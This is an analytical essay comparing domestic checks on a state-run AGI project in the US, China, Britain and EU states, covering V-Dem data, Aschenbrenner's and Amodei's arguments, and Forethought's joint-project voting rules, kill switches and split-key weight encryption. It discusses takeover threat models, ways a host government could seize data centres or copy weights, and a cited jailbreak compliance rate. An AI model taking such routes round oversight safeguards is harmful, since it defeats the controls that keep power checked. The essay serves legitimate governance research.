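# Domestic checks on a state-run AGI project in the United States, China, Britain and the EU states

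## The question, the candidate winners and how checks are compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or set of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Private companies do most of the work towards it, but governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national security, and some official advisers want the state to take charge. A state-run AGI project is one that a single government owns, directs or controls in practice, including through companies under contract.

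If a state-run AGI project succeeded well ahead of its rivals, other countries might have few ways to restrain the government behind it. Any restraint would have to come from inside the state, from its courts, legislature, ruling party, officials and soldiers. These checks work very differently in the United States, China, Britain, Germany and France. How much does the safety of a state-run project depend on which state wins?

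### A government takes charge of the laboratories

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what could happen if an American president decided that AGI was too dangerous, or too valuable, to leave to private firms. It takes no view on whether this is likely or wise. The president might not need a new law to begin. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that promote the national defence, and control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities those contracts require. Using the Act to direct chips and data centres to the government's project could amount to a ban on competitors, because nobody else would have the computing power to train a leading model. The government would then have something close to a monopoly, even though the companies would still belong to their shareholders.

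Lawyers could dispute this. Hastings-Woodhouse reads the Act's wording as permitting it but calls its feasibility contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The underlying idea has some official backing from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

The question is who could still tell the president no. A domestic check is a person or institution inside a state that can block, inspect, stop or remove those who run the government. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a new check, a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of what those models may do. Under her proposal, technical staff could also trigger an emergency pause and raise objections with their superiors through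 a protected channel. These measures are sensible, but the board's authority would rest on a statute that somebody would have to enforce against the president who commands the project.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note with tentative conclusions, argues that merging competing laboratories removes a check on their conduct. Several competing laboratories can watch one another, because each has the expertise to spot a rival's malpractice and a motive to expose it. Merging them also ties the project more closely to the government, since there is only one president for it to deal with. A single project could have rules that limit its powers and open its work to scrutiny, but these are policy choices that the people in charge can reverse more easily than they can abolish a competitor.

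Forethought grants that this argument has limits. Merging the companies changes less if power would concentrate even with several companies racing. A single project might also race less recklessly and guard its secrets better. Forethought's best guess is still that centralising would do more harm than good, and it says no one should be very confident of the opposite.

The most extreme outcome in this worry is unchecked rule, in which one person or a small group holds power that nobody can block or take away. One suggested way to avoid it is a joint project, in which several governments together fund and oversee an effort to build AGI under agreed voting rules. Forethought has separately proposed a design for such a project.

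### Who could get there first

A race winner is the state whose project reaches AGI first with a lead large enough to matter. The United States is the most likely winner because its companies make the strongest models. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many benchmark results into one index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, narrowly ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Xiaomi is promoting its own product, and the comparison covers only models that anyone can download, so it may miss stronger Chinese systems.

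Index points do not convert neatly into time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. The range is probably more useful than the average, and the estimate is already old for this field. It is also based on released models, and laboratories on both sides keep some work private.

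A takeover could itself change the lead. Forethought expects that pooling American computing power would speed up the American effort but might also prompt China to centralise and try harder to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A successful theft could wipe out a lead of many months. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that without government help companies may be unable to prevent such a theft by a determined state. The laboratories' vulnerability is therefore a reason for a government to step in, but also a reason to doubt that its lead would last.

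Britain and France are possible but unlikely winners. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company. A British government could pass laws binding the staff and offices in London, but the American government could still control the parent company, its money and much of its computing power. France has Mistral, which builds its own models but has not matched the American leaders. Germany has no laboratory of comparable standing. It is included mainly because its constitution lets courts strike down acts of parliament, which British courts cannot do, and because it could be a major partner in a European effort.

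### The nearest things to a state project

No public evidence shows that any government is running a full AGI project. Partial arrangements exist, and the American ones have multiplied quickly.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data with the national laboratories' supercomputers in a single AI platform for research. The programme is large, but its stated purpose is to speed up science, and it does not give the government control of frontier AI companies.

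On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police", the Associated Press reported. That suits the companies, which all have a commercial interest in avoiding stricter rules. Days later Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in October. The force gives the White House a point of contact with the industry and perhaps the beginnings of a command structure, but nothing public so far shows it directing what the companies build.

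China's government has more authority over companies but has announced no central project. It sets national plans for the use of AI across the economy, and its regulators can quickly make companies change their products. In July 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents as new rules approached. This shows that the state controls what companies may sell. It is far harder to see from outside whether the state also decides what they research and how much computing power that research gets. A state-run project includes one that a government controls only in practice, so China could come to have one without announcing it, as could the United States through a sufficiently demanding set of contracts.

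### Five tests for each state

Constitutions are hard to compare as wholes. A narrower comparison asks who, in each state, holds five particular powers over the project.

1. Who can start the project? The leader may need a statute or a cabinet's agreement, or may need only a signature. The Defense Production Act matters because it might let an American president begin alone.

2. Who funds it? A legislature that votes the money each year has a regular chance to refuse. That chance shrinks if the leader can move money between budgets or make companies pay.

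3. Who can inspect it? An inspector needs the legal right to enter, clearance to read secret material and enough technical knowledge to understand it. A committee with only the first of these will learn whatever the project's managers choose to show it.

4. Who can stop it? Courts can issue orders, legislatures can pass laws, and the engineers, officials or soldiers whose labour the project needs can refuse to carry on, for as long as it needs them. An order counts for little if the leader can ignore it or reach the same result by another route.

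5. Who can remove the leader? Voters, a legislature, a party or an army may be able to. The speed of removal matters here as much as the right to do it, because a project might move from a promising model to a decisive one between two elections.

For each power, the legal position can differ widely from practice, as the power to fund shows. The American Constitution gives Congress control of spending, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 reinforces that control. Yet *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Trump administration repeatedly cancelling or reallocating federal money on its own authority during 2025. It also counts at least 17 agencies whose independent inspectors general Trump dismissed, which bears on who could inspect a project housed in one of them.

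A check also has to work in time. Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became very powerful. A court that can halt the project in its first year, when it still depends on outside money and thousands of staff, has a different kind of power from one that hears the case after AGI exists.

### What V-Dem measures

Two indices from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, give a rough idea of how well legislatures and courts restrain governments in practice. According to V-Dem, experts on each country score specific features of its politics, typically with five or more experts per feature. V-Dem then combines the scores into indices that run from 0 to 1 and publishes an uncertainty range for each estimate.

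The index of legislative constraints on the executive draws on four questions, according to Williams in *American Backsliding?*: whether the legislature contains effective opposition parties, whether it investigates wrongdoing by the executive, whether it regularly questions officials, and whether the executive faces oversight. The judicial index covers how far the executive respects the constitution and complies with court rulings, and how independently judges can act, according to Our World in Data's *Judicial constraints on the executive index (central estimate)* (2026).

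The American figures changed sharply in one year. The table also includes V-Dem's broader indices. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elections and the freedoms around them, and the Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive and the rule of law.

| V-Dem measure, United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 | −0.25 |
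| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 | 0.57 | −0.18 |
| Electoral Democracy Index | 0.84 | 0.74 | −0.10 |

Nord and colleagues say that the American index of legislative constraints fell by one-third. By their own figures it fell by 29 per cent, which is still the largest one-year fall in the American record and leaves the index at its lowest point in over a century. The judicial index is also at its lowest since 1900, though it fell much less and remains high.

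The legislative index draws on two indicators, each scored from 0 to 4, that bear directly on who could inspect an AGI project. Between 2023 and 2025, investigations by the legislature fell from 3.7 to 2.3, and "executive oversight" fell from 3.2 to 1.4. Nord and colleagues present both as oversight by Congress, but V-Dem's own statement describes executive oversight as the work of bodies other than the legislature. On that reading, the steeper fall was in oversight by auditors, prosecutors and similar watchdogs, who were the most likely to have been on site.

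Williams also points out that Congress's behaviour changed in 2025, although the law did not. In the answers behind the index, he found that the experts were mostly uncertain whether Congress would hold the executive to account, rather than sure that it would not. Behaviour can recover faster than a constitution, for instance after an election, but it can also collapse faster. How far Congress would check a president planning an AGI project would therefore depend on which Congress was sitting at the time.

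The change over ten years is larger still. The United States scored 0.85 on the Liberal Democracy Index before Trump's first term and had never dropped below 0.80 in the years leading up to it, according to Pew Research Center (2026) and Nord and colleagues. In 2025 it ranked 51st of 179 countries. China was among the lowest-scoring countries, alongside North Korea and Myanmar. Britain and four EU states, not including France or Germany, joined V-Dem's list of countries moving towards autocracy in 2025. These measures cover whole political systems, so they are less informative about a particular court or parliament than the two constraint indices. But they make it risky to assume that a state's reputation in 2015 describes it now.

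The American Liberal Democracy score for 2025 has a range of 0.51 to 0.62, and even the top of that range is well below the 2024 estimate. Pew Research Center also found a decline in all three of the democracy ratings it examined. But experts can share a bias, and a panel of researchers may react strongly to a president most of them dislike. Agreement between several sets of experts does not entirely remove that problem.

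For an AGI project, the bigger problem is that the indices cover legislatures and courts, so they are little help in judging whether a Politburo could overrule a Chinese leader or whether soldiers would refuse an order. A government can also score well for complying with court rulings while using another law to pursue the same end. After the Supreme Court limited Trump's tariffs in early 2026, he imposed a new 10 per cent tariff under a different legal provision. A government with several legal ways to obtain the same computing power could do likewise.

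Secrecy is a worse problem for this method, because V-Dem's experts can score only conduct they can observe or learn about. If a government hid an AGI project from most of its legislature and from every court, no committee would investigate, no judge would issue an order for the executive to defy, and the country's scores might not change.

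## The case that a democratic winner can be trusted with a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for an American government project in 2024, in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. His case rests on two centuries of constitutional history, and one bad year in V-Dem's scores would not refute it. He had recently left OpenAI and was starting an investment firm built around AGI, so he stood to gain or lose money as well as reputation on his forecasts.

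### A president instead of a chief executive

Much of Aschenbrenner's chapter is prediction. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he cannot imagine the US government leaving a decisive weapon to a start-up. He doesn't think the government would have to nationalise the laboratories. It might work with them through contracts or a joint venture, as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, while the laboratories merge more or less voluntarily and Congress approves trillions of dollars for chips and power.

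*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to him, disputes the prediction. It argues that if AGI turns out to be a component of thousands of products, the armed forces could keep their own uses of it secret without controlling the whole industry. That is a fair objection to calling a takeover inevitable, but a president could still choose one, and the argument about trust would then matter just as much.

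That argument starts from the danger of leaving superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to private companies. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be the most powerful weapon in existence, and somebody would have to command it. In a private race, that might be a chief executive, who in his view could plausibly overthrow the American government. The executive would not need the staff's help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. Aschenbrenner does not trust company boards either. He writes that the laboratories' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days.

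Aschenbrenner argues that the checks on government, by contrast, "have withstood the test of hundreds of years". They include constitutions, courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders. He calls his argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who preferred long-tested institutions to newly designed ones. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years". He also said that the American military could already kill every civilian in the country, and that nobody restrains it by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals.

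He also told Patel what would restrain the project. Congress would have to fund it and should ideally confirm its head. The courts and the First Amendment would still apply. Allied governments would have a say, and engineers could program the AI systems to follow the Constitution, much as officers must refuse unlawful orders. Of the five tests, these restraints mainly concern who funds the project and who can stop it, and have little to do with who could inspect it.

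Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, as his model. Control of spending is the most concrete check on his list, but it failed in that case. Congress voted the money for the bomb, and most members did not know what they were paying for. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the project, and he says a new one should not repeat this.

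Patel also objected in the interview that a president could do whatever an AI company could do with superintelligence, and he correctly named Donald Trump as the most likely president in 2025. He said American institutions had "almost broken a bunch of times". He thought that two centuries without a dictator, like eighty years without a nuclear war, do not prove that the risk was low. He also asked why a Burkean would want to overturn the balance between private and public power, which has lasted for hundreds of years as well.

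Aschenbrenner answered that this balance lasted because the government always had the biggest guns, and no company's chief executive had ever been able to launch nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against letting a single company control superintelligence. But it also limits what the 200-year record can prove, because in that time no American president had a weapon that could run the country without the cooperation of a great many people.

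A democratic government's record with nuclear weapons does not show that it can be trusted with superintelligence. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* points out that nobody can bomb a population into a chosen form of society, whereas an obedient superintelligence could carry out its holder's aims in detail. The commenter also complains that "the government" is really a collection of individuals with their own incentives, some of them monstrous.

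*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a national project should work, also expresses less confidence than Aschenbrenner. It warns that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this" and calls for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence unchecked. The comparison is odd, because an American president can order a nuclear launch without the consent of Congress or any other official.

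### Why it might matter who gets there first

Other supporters of an American lead have explained more fully why AI would make dictatorship worse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's dictators are constrained because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Powerful AI could do much of this work instead. Amodei describes armed drones that follow every citizen, systems that search a whole country's communications for disloyalty, and personal AI agents that shape their users' opinions over years.

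Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) applies the argument to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The paper's main evidence is Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human staff could not manage alone. Aschenbrenner takes the same reasoning further in another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argues that coups and popular revolts would no longer threaten a leader who controlled a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force, so his dictatorship, unlike all past ones, might never end.

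So far, this is a reason to fear AI in the hands of any dictator. For the race to be decisive, as its supporters claim, AI must also give the leading country lasting power over the rest. Writers on AI call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Aschenbrenner gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage. Amodei adds that each generation of AI can help build the next, which might let the leading country keep widening its lead.

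If these claims are right, the first country to build such systems could set the terms for everyone else. Anthropic concludes that the responsibility should rest with democratically elected governments. It also argues that a comfortable lead would leave time for caution, and that Chinese laboratories are currently less cautious. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. These figures reflect company practices, which could change quickly, and provide little evidence of what the Party would do with AGI.

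Amodei also writes that even if several countries had powerful AI and none could overpower the others, each could still repress its own people. This weakens the case for treating the race as decisive, because an American victory might protect Americans from the Chinese government but not from their own. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line.

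Anthropic, an American laboratory, has an obvious commercial interest in the policies it advocates. It wants tighter controls on the chips that Chinese companies can buy, smuggle or rent abroad, and action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. It also wants the US government to promote American AI overseas. Each of these policies would weaken its Chinese competitors or enlarge its own market. The company says that closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation might together secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

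The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and also notes the company's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that Amodei treats the commercial race as beyond anyone's control, when leaders like him choose to take part in it.

None of this makes the account of Xinjiang false. Amodei has also asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block unsafe models, which would bind Anthropic too. I would discount the paper most heavily where it claims that the policies Anthropic wants are also the ones that would keep the world safe. The paper also doesn't advocate a state-run project, but a future in which American companies lead and democratic governments protect their lead.

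### Amodei's warnings about democracies

Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI second among the actors he fears most, behind the CCP and ahead of AI companies. He wants to arm them against autocracies but compares them to an immune system, which can turn on the body it protects. Democracies normally have rules that stop their armies and intelligence services from acting against their own citizens. In the United States these include the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police. A government might get round such rules with AI tools, because so few people would be needed to operate them. He adds that some of the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, but he does not say which democracies.

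Amodei gives an example of how the law could fall behind. The American government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution, but until now nobody could have sorted through the recordings. AI could transcribe them all and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. Amodei regards mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home as entirely illegitimate, and would support new legislation or even a constitutional amendment against them. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee these weapons directly.

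His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, turns these worries into four proposals:

- Autonomous weapons should respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority.
- The government should not be able to use fully autonomous weapons at home, including for law enforcement.
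- Congress should close the loophole that lets agencies buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing hostile action by the government, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government uses in that case.

These ideas are useful, and the off switch is the most interesting because it would give judges some physical control over the weapons as well as the authority to issue an order. But the proposals mostly limit what a government may do to its citizens with existing AI. They do not specify who may start a national project, who may inspect its laboratories or how anyone would remove a president who misused the project.

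The same essay proposes a testing regime modelled on aviation safety, in which independent evaluators examine the most powerful models and the government can block their release. That could work reasonably well for private companies, but in a state-run project the government would be deciding whether to block its own model. Amodei seems to see the broader danger. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, which is hard to read as an endorsement of a national project.

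### The argument from correcting mistakes

The best reason to prefer a democratic winner is that democracies can correct their mistakes, which doesn't depend on Americans being wiser or kinder. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and wants to keep "mechanisms of error correction". A free press can expose a bad decision even when the government would rather hide it. Voters can replace the leader who made it, and the successor has no particular reason to defend it. Under one-party rule, the people who made the mistake can often decide whether anyone may discuss it.

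*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends this to moral mistakes. OscarD, who is not American, asks whether he supports the United States only because he has more friends there. He concedes that a CCP that no longer feared losing power might relax its control over daily life, and that superintelligent planning might avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. He tentatively expects average welfare in a CCP-dominated future to be fairly high, though he admits that entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed their control.

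OscarD thinks it would lack moral progress. Over recent centuries people came to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and he believes most of that change began in the West. In a plural society the next unpopular idea can still win people over, while a few entrenched leaders might preserve today's errors for as long as they ruled. The result could be a pretty good future that fell far short of the best one. He points to Taiwan, which shares China's heritage but has democratic institutions, as evidence that the problem is the system of government rather than Chinese culture.

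I find this a persuasive reason to prefer an open society, but a weaker reason to trust a secret project inside one. Secrecy can keep reporters from exposing what the project does, and the next election may come too late if, as Aschenbrenner thinks, a lead of only months could be decisive. He also expects that "anyone" would find it difficult to resist the temptation to use superintelligence to crush opposition, and that presumably includes Americans.

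### Better than China may not be good enough

Some people doubt that an American winner would be better than a Chinese one, as the LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* shows. Even if it would be, that leaves open how far an American winner could be trusted with a national project.

If, to use invented numbers, a Chinese victory had an 80 per cent chance of ending in unchecked rule and an American victory had a 20 per cent chance, anyone who had to choose between them should choose the American one. They should still be alarmed by a one-in-five chance of permanent dictatorship. If a joint project had a 10 per cent chance, they should prefer that, unless it was so slow or leaky that it let China win. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Anthropic offers such estimates, and ranking the two countries cannot show how large the risks are. Judging the strength of American checks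 requires separate evidence, and V-Dem's latest scores for Congress are not reassuring.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to work in a coalition with Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries, partly because this would provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. An ally with that kind of veto would have real power over the project for as long as the Americans honoured the agreement. Amodei proposes a looser coalition in which members would share chips, intelligence and defence, and would have to reject AI-powered repression, but would keep full authority over their own affairs. An ally could threaten to leave, but it would have no vote on what the American government did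 with its own AI.

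## The case for a joint project whichever state leads

A joint project would give America's allies a vote, which they would not have in Amodei's coalition. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such a project. Its central idea is that giving allies influence over only a few decisions would remove most of the danger, while Washington runs the project day to day.

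Forethought, a research organisation, published the series in January 2026 as work in progress and doesn't currently plan to take most of it further. The main proposal's author has also grown more hesitant, and a footnote in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, gives two reasons. AI systems that do AI research may speed up progress less than the author once expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill, who leads this work, offers the coalition mainly as a safer alternative to an American project, and not necessarily as the ideal.

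### How an AGI project could become a government

Developers set out how an AI should behave in a document called a model specification. Somebody must decide what the first AGI's specification contains, interpret it where it is unclear and approve any changes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) predicts that the project's governing board will have the final say. If AGI then took over AI research and quickly produced superintelligence, the board would control systems far ahead of anything elsewhere. It might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other armies without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The board would then in effect govern the world, even if nobody had planned that.

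Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, how much the project still needs from outsiders and who runs it. A government can watch a company and seize it, but no higher authority can do the same to a government, although other states could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until it shared the model weights.

As Forethought accepts, a coalition would be harder to threaten than a single government because it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. A joint project would therefore weaken some of the remaining outside checks, and its safety would depend heavily on whether its members could restrain one another.

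### Several leaders instead of one

Forethought thinks that in a joint project, if one government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar 2026), the forum version of the same note, illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. In the model, the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses, so a project under one leader has a 20 per cent chance of being in the wrong hands. If four such leaders would all have to agree before the project could become autocratic, the chance falls to 0.16 per cent (0.2⁴).

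The main proposal makes a similar point about the median leader. Few leaders of democracies want autocracy, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than one picked at random. In a group of nine, the median leader wants autocracy only if at least five do. If each leader again has a 20 per cent chance of wanting it, the probability of that is about 2 per cent.

Both calculations assume that the leaders' failings are independent, which is doubtful. America's bad year in V-Dem's scores was also a bad one for Britain and four EU states. A financial crisis or a wave of effective propaganda could push several countries the same way at once. If there were a 5 per cent chance of something that corrupted every member together, adding more members could never bring the risk below 5 per cent. That would still be much lower than 20 per cent, so the argument still holds, but less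 strongly.

The reasoning applies even if the United States isn't ahead. A British or German leader could also turn out to be the one in five, though how much a coalition lowers the risk depends on which state is ahead.

Forethought would limit control to democracies. It argues that going from one ruler to a represented population of a hundred million is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people adds only about one more. It values moral diversity because a wider range of views makes it more likely that at least some of those in charge are thoughtful and willing to compromise. It doubts that Washington would join a global democracy. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely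 to join a joint project.

Counting in powers of ten is a questionable way to measure fairness, because it makes excluding more than seven billion people seem minor. The measure also does little by itself to favour a joint project over a national one. The United States already has more than 300 million people and the proposed founders together have a little over twice as many, so if American democracy held, the coalition would add less than one order of magnitude. Almost all of the gain comes from making it less likely that one person ends up in control, so the case for a joint project depends on how well its members could prevent that.

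### What the voting rules allow

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) calls its design "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. It would have nine founding members:

- The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement.
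- The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry.

France is not among them. China could join only as a non-founding member, because Forethought presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

Countries would get votes according to their ownership shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent together, an average of less than 2 per cent each. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies would get no votes.

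Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These major decisions include choosing the company to build the AGI, setting limits on its model specification, deploying models and releasing their weights. The draft treaty attached to the proposal requires two-thirds of the votes but does not separately require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

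| | Ordinary decision | Major decision, main proposal | Major decision, draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | More than half | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Founders needed | No minimum | Six of nine | No minimum |
| Could Washington carry it alone? | Yes | No | No |
| Could Washington block it alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could any four other founders block it? | No | Yes | No |

With 52 per cent of the vote, Washington can pass any ordinary decision even if everyone else opposes it. It can also block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48 per cent. Under the main proposal, any four founders could also block a major decision, because only five would be left to support it. For example, New Zealand, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands could together stop the release of a model that Washington wanted to deploy.

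Under the draft treaty, Washington's eight founding partners could not block a major decision on their own. Such a decision needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52 per cent, and it could get the other 14.7 per cent from countries outside the founding group. The draft also leaves open whether shares that carry no votes count towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares were excluded, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could make major decisions alone. These may be oversights in an unfinished note, but the allies' veto depends on fixing them.

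It is also unclear whether the list of major decisions, which includes when to deploy a model, covers using the model inside the project. If it doesn't, a simple majority could decide to use AGI to build its successor, and the whole argument is based on the danger of that step.

The original Intelsat gives some reason to think that a dominant America might accept limits. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, so some European governments had to agree. For some of those decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. A second agreement, in force from 1973, capped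 the American share at 40 per cent.

But the negotiators in 1964 all expected America's technical lead to shrink, so Washington gave up later influence that it expected to lose anyway. An American lead in AGI might grow instead. The treaty Forethought proposes would also be interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The allies could have to negotiate those arrangements when their bargaining power was weakest.

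America's allies have more bargaining power before AGI exists than after. Nobody can currently replace the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for producing advanced chips, and the Netherlands and its partners could threaten to withhold this equipment. Allies could also offer money, talented researchers and first claim on new chips. Forethought admits that many of the threats on its list look unlikely today. It also notes that American dependence on allies could end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI, after which threats to cut off supplies would be much weaker.

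### Kill switches and split keys

Voting rules can't stop a host willing to ignore them. Once AGI existed, the American government could take full control of the data centres on its soil and run the models for itself. It could also vote down any penalty, because the draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision. Forethought therefore adds two technical safeguards against a seizure.

The first is a set of kill switches. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The proposal doesn't specify whether one leader could do this alone. If so, any founding country could demand concessions by threatening to shut down the whole project.

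The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a way round this, designed to protect foreign investors in a private AGI company. Each participating country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only while a minimum number of messages arrive. If there were eight foreign founders and the minimum were three, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut down the data centres, and they could do so without getting past American guards.

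The second safeguard protects the model weights. The project would encrypt them so that decryption required the parts held by at least six of the nine founders. Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method that encodes a secret number as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis. Each founder would know one other point on the curve. The curve is chosen so that any six points are enough to work out the secret, but five don't rule out any possible value. The founders would probably use this method to protect the short key that decrypts the weights.

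Both safeguards have gaps. A computer normally needs the decrypted weights to run a model, so a government that seized a working data centre might be able to copy them. Engineers with physical control of the building might also disable the switch before anyone used it. The safeguards would work best if the other founders saw the seizure coming, so inspection is as important as the switch.

The United States might refuse these arrangements, since six of the other founders could unlock the weights without its consent. Forethought concedes that Washington plausibly wouldn't accept the kill switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. An American president would be more likely to accept this version because the other founders couldn't destroy American chips, but that also makes it a weaker check.

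### Would anyone be able to hold it to account?

Voters would control a joint project only indirectly. They elect a government, which appoints a governor, who casts one vote among many on questions that are probably secret. Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy, argued in 1999 that international organisations cannot be democratic. He thought that citizens already struggled to control their own governments' foreign policy, and that handing decisions to a more distant body would weaken their control further.

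In a 2005 article on abuses of power in world politics, Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane agree that there is no global electorate, but argue that elections are only one way to hold the powerful to account. An institution may also have to answer to the governments that fund it, to courts, to markets or to its peers. Several governments with a veto and a kill switch could be a serious check of this kind, though not a democratic one. Their control over funding would be a weaker check, because founders invest in proportion to their shares, so most of their money would come from Washington.

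A joint project also only has to be better than the realistic alternative. A Dutch or Japanese voter has no say in an American project, and most members of Congress had none in the Manhattan Project. A joint project is less clearly better for Americans, because a president could blame the allies for unpopular decisions or cite their secrets as a reason to keep Congress out. The draft treaty gives no national parliament a right to inspect the project, and adding that right would be an easy improvement.

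Most of humanity would still have little or no say. Forethought says its proposed founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, and defends it only as possibly the best arrangement Washington would accept.

### Speed and secrecy

International bodies have a reputation for being slow, and Bostrom doubts that many of them could run a competitive AGI project. None runs a leading AI effort now. He also worries about spies, because it would be hard to keep code and models secret in a project with staff from many countries, even if only allies could join. Bostrom is promoting a rival plan, in which people and governments around the world would buy shares in AGI companies. He thinks established property law would be quicker to use and more robust than a new treaty.

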